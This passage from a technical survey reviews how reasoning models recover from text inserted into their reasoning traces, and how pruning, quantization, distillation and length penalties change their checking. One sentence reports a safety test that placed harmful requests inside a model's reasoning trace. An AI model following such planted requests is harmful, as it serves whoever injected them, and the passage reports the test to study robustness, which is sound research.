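Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, use a harsher interruption. They would keep between 0 and 80% of the model's trace for the same two-digit problem, add a short transition ("Wait. Let me think"), and then insert the first fifth of a trace the model had written for a different question, such as how many divisors 360 has. Their score, recoverability, is the share of completed traces that end in the right answer, 64. A model that continues the inserted reasoning will answer 24, so nobody has to judge whether the inserted text is misleading.

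If the trace about divisors were 3,000 tokens long, the insertion would be 600 tokens, whereas the first protocol inserts one sentence. When Li and Goyal keep 0% of the original trace, the two-digit number does not appear in the trace, so the model has to go back to the question in the prompt.

Five models took both tests on mathematics problems:

| | One unrelated sentence, 10% into the trace | One unrelated sentence, 30% in | A fifth of another trace, at the start | A fifth of another trace, 20% in |
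|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.5% | 83.3% | 44.0% | 66.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.9% | 97.8% | 48.5% | 77.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.5% | 95.6% | 65.5% | 81.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.1% | 97.9% | 21.0% | 70.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 96.6% | 92.0% | 53.0% | 79.5% |

The first two columns give the share of problems on which the model was majority robust, and the last two give recoverability.

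### Why the two tests disagree

The position of the insertion seems to matter most. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B recovered 21.0% of the time when the foreign passage came at the start of the trace, 70.5% when a fifth of its own reasoning came first, and 90.5% when three fifths did. Li and Goyal suspect that models rely on restating the question at the beginning. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace, recovery from an insertion at the start improved in all 15 models they tested, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's recovery rate rose to 74.5%.

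That experiment is suggestive, but something else probably differed between the two runs, because scores also changed by up to 34 points at later positions, where the model's first paragraph should already have been present. Still, von Recum's earliest cut usually leaves some of the model's own opening in place, which could explain much of the gap.

Once an insertion is long, its length matters less than one might expect. Li and Goyal doubled the insertion from a fifth to two fifths of a trace, using a harder set of problems that each model could not always solve. At the four positions they tested with both lengths, average recovery across the 15 models fell from about 51% to 47%. Going from one sentence to several hundred tokens may have a larger effect.

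The source of the distracting passages hardly matters. When Li and Goyal took them from other models, 14 of the 15 scores changed by less than 5 points.

The choice of measure explains some of the difference. If a model gave the right answer in 80% of its continuations on every problem, it would be majority robust (at least five successes in eight) on about 94% of the problems. With a success rate of 30%, it would be majority robust on only 6%. The majority rule therefore raises high scores towards 100% and lowers low ones, so it could explain part of the gap between the 30% and 20% columns in the table but can't turn 21% into 94%.

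The choice of problems does not explain the lower scores either. Von Recum and colleagues used problems that all of their models had solved, while Li and Goyal's shared set contained only problems that all 15 models solved in eight out of eight attempts. Difficulty does matter within Li and Goyal's harder set. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered 58.9% of the time on problems it always solved, and 16.1% of the time on those it solved once in eight attempts. But it would solve the harder problems only about 12.5% of the time without any insertion, so the low score mostly reflects an inability to solve them.

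### Recognising a bad thought and continuing it anyway

An insertion at the very start is the hardest case in Li and Goyal's test, and Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, used it throughout. They opened the trace with one of four kinds of unhelpful thought:

- uninformative rambling, such as "Let me check that", with nothing about the problem
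- an irrelevant trace, which solves a different question
- a misdirecting trace, which solves a slightly altered version of the question, for example finding *p*(6) for one polynomial when the question asks for *p*(8) of another
- an incorrect trace, which attempts the right question but reaches a wrong answer

They first showed these thoughts to R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and asked whether each one was helpful. The large models recognised irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly. Incorrect thoughts were much harder to identify, and the models were better at solving a question from scratch than at judging someone else's wrong solution to it.

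Yang and colleagues then inserted the same thoughts into the models' reasoning traces. Without them, every model averaged above 70% accuracy on five sets of mathematics, science and programming questions. Accuracy fell with every kind of inserted thought, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. Evidently, a model can recognise that a thought is irrelevant and still fail to abandon it.

The comparison makes recognition look somewhat better than it is. In the first task, the instructions named the fault to look for, and the testers made the model begin by considering whether the thought had it. Nothing in the second task prompted the model to check for the fault.

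Yang and colleagues read 30 failures in which the 70-billion-parameter model had been given the first tenth of an irrelevant thought. The model continued the inserted reasoning in 28 of them, although it stopped to reconsider at least once in 29. It checked its steps within the wrong problem but did not detect that the problem was wrong, so a simple count of its checks would not have revealed the failure.

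In 16 of 30 successes examined, the model detected during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In 9 it returned to the right question only when writing its final response, and in the other 5 it was right by luck.

After a short irrelevant thought, the model only has to change direction. Full-length misdirecting and incorrect thoughts end with a final answer, so the model has to resume work on a problem that appears solved.

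### Errors in a single step

A wrong step does far less damage than a long unrelated passage. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open models on 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They made seven kinds of edit at five points in each trace, which produced about 2.9 million continuations. The table gives the share of mathematics problems on which each model was majority robust after five of the edits, all at the 10% point:

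| | Correct step from another model | Wrong step | Unrelated sentence | Wikipedia paragraph | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 81.6% | 82.5% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 96.8% | 94.9% | 93.2% | 86.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 91.7% | 90.5% | 93.3% | 77.9% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 99.1% | 84.0% | 97.1% | 80.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 91.8% | 98.0% | 81.3% |
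| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 91.9% | 93.8% | 92.9% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 97.5% | 94.1% | 94.4% | 83.2% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 48.7% | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 96.6% | 84.7% | 99.1% |

The correct step is a rough control. Compared with it, a wrong step lowered scores by at most 3.5 points, so most of the smallest model's failures have little to do with the error. The other two edits, a false mathematical fact and random characters scattered through a step, also did little harm to most models.

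EXAONE-Deep-32B is the exception, recovering from nearly every wrong step but from fewer than half of the unrelated sentences inserted early. Its recovery rate for unrelated sentences rises to 80.4% when they appear 90% of the way through the reasoning trace. Most models recover more often from later edits, but QwQ-32B's recovery rate falls from 84.7% to 76.5% as the Wikipedia paragraph moves from the 10% point to the 90% point.

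Some of the inserted errors were easy to catch. In the two-digit problem, the false fact is that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front. The problem implies that nine times the number is 12 more, so rereading the question exposes the conflict, as it did for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Other inserted steps may not have been errors. An ordinary model was asked to write wrong steps, but the published example correctly restates that 500 plus the original number is 12 less than nine times that number.

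Repeated errors lower the accuracy of weak models. Von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps into reasoning traces for logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five, while QwQ-32B's fell only from 99.8% to 99.1%.

In another test, one model continued another's edited trace. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it took over from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. When the smaller model took over from QwQ-32B, it recovered on 67.1%, barely more than the 65.3% it achieved with its own traces. Recovery therefore depends mainly on the model that continues the trace.

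*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often give a correct final answer despite an inserted error that corrupts the reasoning trace. A score based on final answers counts these cases as recoveries, even though the error remains uncorrected in the trace.

### Which corruptions do most harm

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) compared five kinds of corruption in short solutions to school arithmetic problems in *Fragile Thoughts*. They gave 13 models the first few steps of a solution and asked them to finish it. Several replies refer to "the partial solution", so the models apparently treated the steps as someone else's work. This makes the test closer to an error in a user's message than to thought injection.

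The effect of each corruption is the change in accuracy from the clean partial solution to the corrupted one, in percentage points:

| Corruption | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false result, such as 3 + 4 = 8 | −18.0 | −58 | −7 | +1 |
| A change of units | −8.6 | −33 | −8 | −2 |
| A false equation attributed to the problem's author | −2.8 | −7 | 0 | +1 |
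| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant extra remarks | −0.4 | −6 | 0 | +1 |

In one problem, the corrupted solution gives 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o-mini halves this without correcting it and gets 27 instead of 28. In another, the corrupted solution gives 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash calls this a typo and corrects it. Mistral Large writes that it will review the partial solution, then calculates 33 without mentioning the 89, so a reader looking for an explicit correction would miss the repair.

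The abstract reports a 20 to 30% loss from unit changes even in the largest models, but the results for individual models show losses of only 1 to 8 points. Some of those losses may reflect scoring rather than faulty reasoning. Aravindan and Kejriwal caution that many questions do not specify a unit, so a model could give the right quantity in seconds and get no credit because the expected answer is in minutes.

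All these errors were introduced from outside the model. A model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems it finds difficult, where recovery should be harder. Nyandwi and colleagues looked at responses in which they had detected a failure, without inserting anything. On MATH-500, reasoning models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of such responses, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. But on LogiQA2, a logic test, ordinary models recovered more often than reasoning models. Even 40.8% is far below the near-perfect recovery that von Recum and colleagues found on problems their models had already solved.

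### Doubt after an edit

Models usually respond to an edit by expressing doubt. Von Recum and colleagues examined the 20 sentences after each edit and used a language model to label those that treated earlier reasoning as mistaken or irrelevant. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences fit this description. The share rose sharply after most edits, especially insertions of noise or errors, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The largest group of responses typically used phrases like "Wait, no".

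Doubt was slightly more common in traces that later reached the right answer. This is weak evidence that doubt causes recovery, since a model that has detected an error is likely both to express doubt and to correct the error. The doubt labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (a kappa of 0.87), but half of the sentences in that check were artificial variations on doubtful phrases, which are probably easier to classify than real text.

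Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. An ordinary model reworded the trace up to the cut, with instructions to keep all the information. Doubt fell to 6.8% of sentences in the reworded text and remained low, at 7.6%, in the reasoning that followed. The reasoning models evidently continued in the more confident style, as Hristov's agents did after reading terse notes.

In the two-digit problem, the original trace represents the number by its two digits, then raises the question of whether "there's a simpler way to think about it". The paraphrase replaces that open question with a decision to use *N* directly for simplicity, although the mathematical content is similar.

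Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit. When the edit came 10% of the way through the trace, the share of problems on which a model was majority robust was 6 to 19 percentage points lower after paraphrasing than after a correct step from another model for six of the nine models. For the other three, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, it was less than one point lower.

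This comparison is somewhat unfair because paraphrasing changes the whole trace so far, while the other edits change one step. But the amount of rewritten text can't fully explain the difference. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the majority-robust share rose from 83.2% when the paraphrase covered the first tenth of the trace to 97.1% when it covered nine tenths. By the later point, the model had done most of its reasoning, so a confident style had less left to affect.

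Information lost in paraphrasing is another possible cause. GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 paraphrased mathematics traces equivalent to the originals, so a few may have lost information. This alone seems unlikely to explain why several models dropped more than 15 points while QwQ-32B barely dropped, unless QwQ-32B was much better at restoring what was missing.

Von Recum and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy after paraphrasing to suppressed doubt, which ends the reasoning too early. The changes in trace length only partly support this explanation. Paraphrasing shortened traces by about 60% in three models and by 22 to 44% in four others. QwQ-32B's traces became 44% shorter with no real loss of accuracy, so much of the missing text was probably unnecessary. Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote more than three times as much as before and still did worse. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also wrote much more, but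 it did so after every kind of edit, so the increase probably has little to do with paraphrasing.

The other edits mostly made reasoning longer. A wrong step added 9 to 32% to its length in eight of the nine models. A Wikipedia paragraph added at least 53% in every model and 665% in the smallest, not counting the paragraph itself. Final accuracy can therefore look almost normal even when the model needs much longer reasoning to reach the answer.

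### Adding "Wait" after an edit

If an edit does harm because the model fails to stop and reconsider, then prompting it to do so should help. Von Recum and colleagues tested this on the logic problems by adding the single word "Wait" immediately after each edit. The table gives the average gain across models in the share of problems on which they were majority robust, in percentage points:

| Edit | "Wait" 10% into the trace | "Wait" 90% into the trace |
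|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 20.5 | 6.7 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Paraphrase | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Random characters | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| False fact | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Wrong step | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Correct step from another model | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The word helped most after an early unrelated sentence. This edit resembles the opening of a normal trace ("Okay, so I need to…"), so it may be less likely to provoke doubt than a paragraph about history. The word had little room to improve recovery from wrong steps, because models already recovered from most of them. Averaged over all seven edits at the 10% point, EXAONE-Deep-32B gained 10.9 points and QwQ-32B only 0.3.

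The small gain after paraphrasing is evidence against the idea that a lack of expressed doubt explains most of the damage. However, one "Wait" may not be enough to counter the confident text before it.

Yang and colleagues used a longer prompt, "But wait, let me think again." It raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points after incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting thoughts, and by 2 to 13 points after the other kinds. The models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy after the first two kinds. A general instruction to look for mistakes, given with the question, changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points.

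A prompt at the right place in the trace therefore works better than advance advice, which supports the idea that models sometimes lack a trigger for checking. Recovery was still incomplete, as it was when "Wait" restored only part of the accuracy lost to irrelevant context. This suggests that once a trace contains a complete wrong solution, a model may still miss the fault when prompted to look again.

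### Larger models and different training

Larger models withstand some insertions better, but not others. Aravindan and Kejriwal found that models lost about 17 fewer points to false arithmetic for each tenfold increase in size. This figure is rough, partly because they assumed that commercial models with unpublished sizes had 1 or 1.5 trillion weights. In von Recum's tests, the smallest model was also generally the weakest.

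Yang and colleagues found that larger models did not recover better from irrelevant thoughts inserted into their reasoning traces. When only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought was inserted, the smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and larger models had no advantage in two other families. With full-length irrelevant thoughts, models of all sizes did about equally badly. In a related safety test, the smallest model in each family was also the least likely to follow harmful requests placed in its trace.

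These results may reflect different skills. A model needs arithmetic to spot a false sum, and larger models are better at arithmetic. To leave an irrelevant line of reasoning, it has to stop writing text that it could continue fluently, and larger models may be more likely to keep going. None of the studies tests this explanation directly.

Li and Goyal found that a model's skill at ordinary problems was a poor predictor of how often it recovered. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% on five mathematics tests but recovered from 98.4% of interruptions. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average, 82.6%, but recovered from only 33.4%. Recovery averaged 74.9% in mathematics across all 15 models and 59.1% in programming across the 14 tested on it.

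Li and Goyal tested whether training was responsible by training two small Qwen2.5 models to imitate traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. All the traces ended in correct answers, and the resulting models scored about equally well on ordinary problems. But the models that imitated AM-Thinking-32B became significantly worse at recovering, like their teacher. This suggests that traces with correct answers can pass on a weakness that ordinary tests do not reveal.

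Reinforcement learning then removed this difference. It raised recovery by 15 to 29 points in the models trained to imitate AM-Thinking-32B, but raised their scores on ordinary problems by only 5 to 8 points. Li and Goyal suggest that reinforcement learning helps because it exposes the model to its own failed attempts and rewards recovery from them, whereas imitation training uses only successful examples. They did not test this explanation, and among the 15 existing models, those trained with reinforcement learning had no consistent advantage.

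The amount of training data also seems to matter. LIMO-32B, which was trained on 817 carefully chosen examples, recovered only 29.3% of the time. When Li and Goyal trained smaller models on 600 to 800 such examples, recovery varied widely between training checkpoints, even when their scores on ordinary problems were similar. Recovery was much steadier in models trained on 8,000 or more examples.

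Inserted text can also be correct, and a model should then use it. Li and Goyal tested this "guidability" on problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They started the model's trace with the first 20 to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On the mathematics problems shared by all ten models, none solved more than 9.2%. With the same kind of help, models solved at least 98% of the problems they could already do alone, so the unfamiliar source was not the obstacle. Across each model's own set of hard problems, 18.6% of the inserted passages already contained the right answer, but the models sometimes rejected it and reached a wrong one.

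## What pruning and further training do to checking

Irrelevant context and inserted text change what a model reads. Developers also change the model itself, often to make it cheaper to run, and three methods are common:

- **Pruning** removes parts of the network. It can delete whole layers, the successive stages of processing that every token passes through, or set individual weights to zero.
- **Quantization** stores each weight less precisely, for example in 3 or 4 bits instead of 16.
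- **Distillation** trains a model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models this way.

After such a change, some models check too little and others can't stop checking.

### Calibration on ordinary text

A pruning method has to decide which weights matter. Most methods run sample text through the model, a step known as calibration, and try to keep each layer's output on that text close to the original. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, write the task for one layer as:

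minimise ‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖², with at most *S* non-zero weights in *Ŵ*

- *W* holds the layer's original weights and *Ŵ* the pruned ones.
- *X* holds the activations that enter the layer as the model processes the calibration text.
- ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences.

The choice of calibration text affects which weights pruning removes. Wanda, a simple pruning method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input. Suppose a weight of 0.5 receives an input of strength 0.1 on web pages but 2 during long reasoning. It scores 0.05 on web pages and 1 on reasoning traces, so pruning calibrated on web pages could remove a weight that is important for long reasoning.

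Lucas and colleagues set half the weights of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to zero. The original model scored 93.6% on MATH-500. The pruned model scored 74.4% after calibration on web text, 81.2% after calibration on mathematics problems, and 90.0% when the calibration text also included the model's own traces for those problems. After calibration on web text, the pruned model also wrote so much more that the test took 135 minutes instead of 23, which defeats much of the purpose of pruning.

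Easy tests can hide this damage. In *Think Before You Prune* (2025), a model pruned with ordinary training text as calibration data lost only 3.3% on school arithmetic but scored 24.2% on AIME.

### Fewer checks after layer pruning

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed one or two whole layers from reasoning models using three methods. ShortGPT deletes the layers that change their input least, Reverse-order deletes layers near the end, and LaCo merges neighbouring layers.

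To see how checking changed, they had GPT-4o-mini count three of Gandhi's habits in the traces of one model, s1.1-7B, on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, after filtering out loops and repetitions. Each cell in the table gives the average count per trace after pruning, followed by the average after further training of the pruned model on reasoning traces.

| | Verification | Backtracking | Subgoal setting |
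|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.17 | 2.07 | 4.97 |
| ShortGPT, one layer | 0.87 → 2.33 | 0.73 → 2.30 | 2.37 → 4.10 |
| ShortGPT, two layers | 0.47 → 2.03 | 0.53 → 2.33 | 1.23 → 3.40 |
| Reverse-order, one layer | 0.43 → 1.97 | 1.73 → 1.97 | 4.20 → 3.83 |
| Reverse-order, two layers | 0.00 → 2.00 | 0.57 → 2.77 | 2.07 → 2.97 |
| LaCo, one layer | 0.87 → 2.03 | 1.67 → 1.83 | 3.10 → 4.07 |
| LaCo, two layers | 0.90 → 2.70 | 1.00 → 2.47 | 0.17 → 3.17 |

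All three habits declined under every method. Wang and colleagues conclude that further training mostly fails to restore them, and 12 of the 18 counts after retraining are below the original. But verification returned to at least 90% of its original level, backtracking often exceeded its original level, and only subgoal setting stayed clearly lower throughout.

Accuracy did not recover in the same way, and the gap between the retrained and original models widened as they got more tokens to reason with. Retraining seems to have restored the appearance of checking more than its usefulness, much as it restored Olmo 3's trace length but not its accuracy when given irrelevant context.

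One AIME problem is to find the least prime *p* whose square divides *n*⁴ + 1 for some *n*, and then the least *m* such that *p*² divides *m*⁴ + 1. The prime is 17 and the answer is 110. The pruned model found 17 and then kept repeating one sentence about it. After retraining, it no longer looped, but it took 11 as the prime and tried *m* = 5. It wrote that 5⁴ + 1 leaves a remainder of 120 when divided by 121, but the remainder is 21. It then gave 5 as its answer, even though the remainder must be 0.

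Loops may explain part of the decline in the counts. About 30% of the original model's traces contained a passage that repeated at least ten times. That share rose to 83% after ShortGPT removed one layer and fell to zero after retraining. A trace full of repetition has less other text that could contain a check, so filtering out the loops would lower the counts even if the model checked just as often in the remaining text. The counts are also small, since an average of 2.17 verifications per problem over 30 problems is only 65 in total.

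Poor calibration can't be the whole cause of the drop in verification, because Reverse-order uses no calibration text and lowered it at least as much as ShortGPT did. Calibration does affect which layers ShortGPT chooses. In Qwen3-8B, it would delete layers 20, 17 and 21 first if calibrated on books, but layers 2, 3 and 1 if calibrated on MATH-500 problems.

### Models that fail to stop

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, set individual weights to zero instead of removing layers, and calibrated mainly on reasoning traces. They then retested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 problems that it had solved before pruning:

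| Weights removed | Still right | Never finished | Finished with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |

Almost all the extra failures at 60% pruning were traces that ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens. In 41.4% of the unfinished traces at this level, the model had already stated the right answer, typically about 2,100 tokens in. On AIME 2025, with 50% of the weights removed, quadrupling the token limit cut unfinished traces from 42.5% to 12.5% but left accuracy nearly unchanged.

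Nguyen and colleagues fed the original model's traces to the pruned model and measured the probability it assigned to ending its reasoning where the original had ended. On MATH-500, this probability was still 0.92 with 60% of the weights removed, but only 0.04 with 70% removed. When the model with 60% removed generated its own text, it tended to get stuck before reaching a good place to stop. On AIME 2025, the chance that one repetitive paragraph would follow another was 33%, compared with 3% for the original.

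They also tried steering with a vector that contrasts finished continuations with ones from the same point that ran to the limit. Adding it to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with 60% of its weights removed raised the completion rate of LiveCodeBench traces from 46.6% to 53.7% and accuracy from 37.6% to 42.9%.

The fix is partial. Averaged over three tests, steering raised that model's accuracy from 44.0% to 47.1%, while the unpruned model scored 71.9%. Further training of the remaining weights raised LiveCodeBench accuracy to 51.8%, so heavy pruning had evidently damaged more than the ability to stop. (The training used traces from the unpruned model, so some of that gain may be new learning.)

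These results are compatible with Wang's. On MATH-500, steering cut paragraphs that open with a cue such as "wait" from 11.5 to 6.8 per 1,000 tokens in the 14B model, and accuracy rose, so many of those paragraphs were probably not useful checks. Wang and colleagues excluded repetition before counting, so their counts could fall even in a model that writes "wait" constantly.

### Separating pruning from quantization

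Developers often prune and quantize the same model, which makes it hard to tell which did the harm. Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, separated the two in Ornith-1.5-122B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Jha kept 64 of the 256 experts per layer, with exactly the same stored weights as in the unpruned 2-bit version, and tested both on 120 programming problems:

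| | Solved | Looped until the token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned, 2-bit | 71 | 44 |
| Unpruned, 2-bit | 107 | 0 |
| Unpruned, 4-bit | 110 | 0 |

In this model, pruning, not quantization, caused the loops. On 130 new problems, stopping each looping reply and trying again, up to three attempts in all, raised the number solved from 89 to 104, so the pruned model could evidently still solve some of the problems it had looped on. When Jha also restored two experts per layer and trained small corrections to the rest, the number rose to 116. Wrong answers fell from 16 to 8 and remaining loops from 9 to 4, so pruning had harmed the model's reasoning as well as its ability to stop.

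Quantization does make some smaller models overthink. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) stored the weights of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in 3 bits. With one quantization method, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average trace grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. They used GPT-5 to sort the wrong answers by cause. Cases where the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it rose from 19 to 139. All other errors rose from 53 to 126, so overthinking caused about half of the quantized model's wrong answers.

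The damage depends on the model and the method. Another 3-bit method left the same model at 71.6%, and 4-bit storage did little harm. A 14B model lost only 4 points on average under the harsher 3-bit method.

Lotfi and colleagues ran the original and quantized models on the same text and compared their next-token predictions. The predictions differed most around words like "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least around mathematical symbols. The original model's predictions were already uncertain where the differences were largest, so a small disturbance could easily make the model express doubt again.

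They then made 50 such words less likely by subtracting a fixed amount λ from each word's score before the model chose each token. This multiplies the word's odds against any unpenalised word by *e*^(−λ), or about 0.37 if λ is 1. Traces became 12 to 23% shorter on average, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. In the 3-bit 1.5B model, errors from abandoning a right answer fell by up to 58%.

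Adding "Wait" helped models recover from inserted errors, but suppressing it helped these quantized models, so whether more checking is good depends on what is wrong with the model.

### How opening words select a style

Distillation can make a model's checking depend on the first word of its trace. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied R1-Distill models. These models learned from the outputs of both DeepSeek-R1, which often backtracks, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that mostly works straight through. When the researchers forced a trace to begin with "Okay" or "Alright", the models backtracked, checked more, wrote much longer traces and did better on mathematics. Openings such as "Let" or "To" led to a linear style with little checking.

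The models often chose the wrong style for the question. They tended to work straight through problems like 6 + 3 in base 7 (the answer is 12), and an opening like "Okay" improved performance on such questions by up to 60%. They tended to reason at length when asked for the capital of a country, but did better with a short, linear answer that began with "To".

This is fragility in the strict sense, because the opening word is irrelevant to the problem. It is also good evidence for the learned-trigger hypothesis, since the models could check their work but did so in response to a poor cue.

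Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues think the cause is that training traces show which approach a writer took but not why. They tested this with small models on a puzzle whose first step has two possible branches, only one of which leads to the target. During training, the models became very confident in whichever branch they chose, even when it was wrong. Models whose training examples included short explanations of each choice kept the ability to find alternatives. The researchers did not retrain the R1-Distill models this way, so their proposed cause is plausible but unproven for backtracking.

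### Effort settings and earlier stopping

Some developers train models to follow a setting for how much to reason. A lower setting gives shorter traces, which might mean that the model reasons more efficiently or just stops sooner. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) distinguished these possibilities by comparing runs on the same question at the same length.

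Carlon and colleagues cut off high-effort runs at the length where a lower-effort run had finished, then made the model answer. Across two gpt-oss models and two tests, the lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than high-effort answers at the same length. When they compared all runs at 512 tokens, most of this advantage came from cases where only the lower-effort run had finished. They found no reliable difference when both were still running. High effort could be more accurate when allowed to finish.

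Lower effort therefore seems mainly to make the model stop earlier. This is useful under a deadline, but the model misses any corrections it would have made later. The loss may be modest, since Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in only 26.5 to 38.2% of cases when it continued at length from reasoning that pointed to a wrong one.

Instructions in the prompt can work differently. Announcing a token limit shortened Qwen3-14B's traces by 12 to 17%, but the size of the limit made little difference. On GPQA-Diamond, the median trace was 3,741 tokens with an announced limit of 512 and 3,925 with one of 16,384. Asking the model to be concise and prioritise an early usable answer raised accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points on a general-knowledge test. The gain was still 2.7 points in cases where neither run had finished, so this instruction changed the reasoning as well as the stopping point.

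### Length penalties

Training can also shorten traces by penalising length. In one experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B received 1 point for a right answer, minus 0.005 for every token. Its average solution on school arithmetic shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. On these figures the average reward still rose:

- before training: 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147
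- after training: 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209

With the penalty, the model gained more from shortening its solutions than it lost from getting some answers wrong. Solutions this short contain little checking to remove, so the model was probably dropping necessary calculations.

More selective methods avoid this trade-off. With *ExpThink* (2026), a model wrote "Wait" 86% less often and a wider set of hesitation words 78.8% less often, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. The number of reasoning steps fell by 63.1%, so hesitation words also became rarer per step. These are only word counts, so the model may have lost some useful checks too.

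*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) describes a method that penalises length only on problems the model has already mastered. The method shortened traces by 20 to 40% with similar or better accuracy. Cutting traces off at a hard limit failed badly. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that penalises the steps that do least to raise the probability of the right answer. It shortened traces by 64.3% and raised accuracy by 5.7%.

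Penalising individual steps is especially risky for checking, because most checks only confirm an answer and would look worthless by this measure. The model could lose a safeguard it occasionally needs even as its average accuracy improves.

### Why length is a poor guide

In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), Jing, Kang and colleagues removed 20% of the weights in the main layers of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, then trained the pruned model to prefer its shorter correct solutions. For problems the pruned model never solved, they used the original model's solutions.

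| Average reasoning length and accuracy | School arithmetic | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 386 tokens, 87.6% | 3,274 tokens, 92.9% | 12,781 tokens, 55.8% |
| Pruned | 799 tokens, 85.7% | 3,780 tokens, 89.8% | 16,497 tokens, 42.3% |
| Pruned, then trained for brevity | 277 tokens, 81.9% | 2,636 tokens, 90.1% | 13,082 tokens, 46.5% |

On school arithmetic, pruning doubled the length of the traces but reduced accuracy only slightly, and nearly all the added text was in traces that finished. On AIME, more traces hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Training for brevity then lowered accuracy on the easy problems and raised it on the hard ones, although the original model's solutions may have contributed to that gain.

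The clearest example is MATH-500, where pruning lengthened traces by 19.8% on the half of the problems that needed the shortest reasoning, and accuracy did not fall. On the 20% that needed the longest reasoning, pruning lengthened traces by a similar 16.0%, but accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Longer traces are not a reliable sign of better accuracy in unpruned models either. *Re²* (2026) reports that wrong traces are noticeably longer than right ones because the model keeps trying to patch a flawed start.

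Linear answers to base-7 questions are the clearest case of too little checking. Layer-pruned models probably also check too little, although their loops make the counts harder to interpret. Quantized models that abandon right answers, pruned models that loop after finding them, and distilled models that deliberate over questions about capital cities all check too much. The retrained s1.1-7B checked about as often as before but benefited less from it.

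A long trace can therefore come from careful work, harmless repetition or a failing attempt, and a short one can come from efficiency or stopping too soon. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to know whether the trace finished, whether the right answer appeared before the end, and whether the later text added anything new.

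## How planning holds up under new names, long tasks and bad first steps

A plan in a reasoning trace is usually a sentence, such as "I'll count the multiples of each and add the two counts." Such a sentence can strongly affect the final answer, but it is hard to judge as right or wrong on its own. A formal plan is a complete list of actions meant to lead from a given start to a given goal, and software can check it by carrying out the actions one at a time. Problems that ask for a formal plan are therefore a stricter test of whether a model can plan, but they reveal less about the plan sentences in its reasoning.

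### A three-block example

A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Suppose blocks A and B are on a table and block C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Each action moves one block onto the table or onto another block, and nothing may be on top of the block being moved or the block it is moved onto. Three actions solve the problem: put C on the table, stack B on C, then stack A on B.

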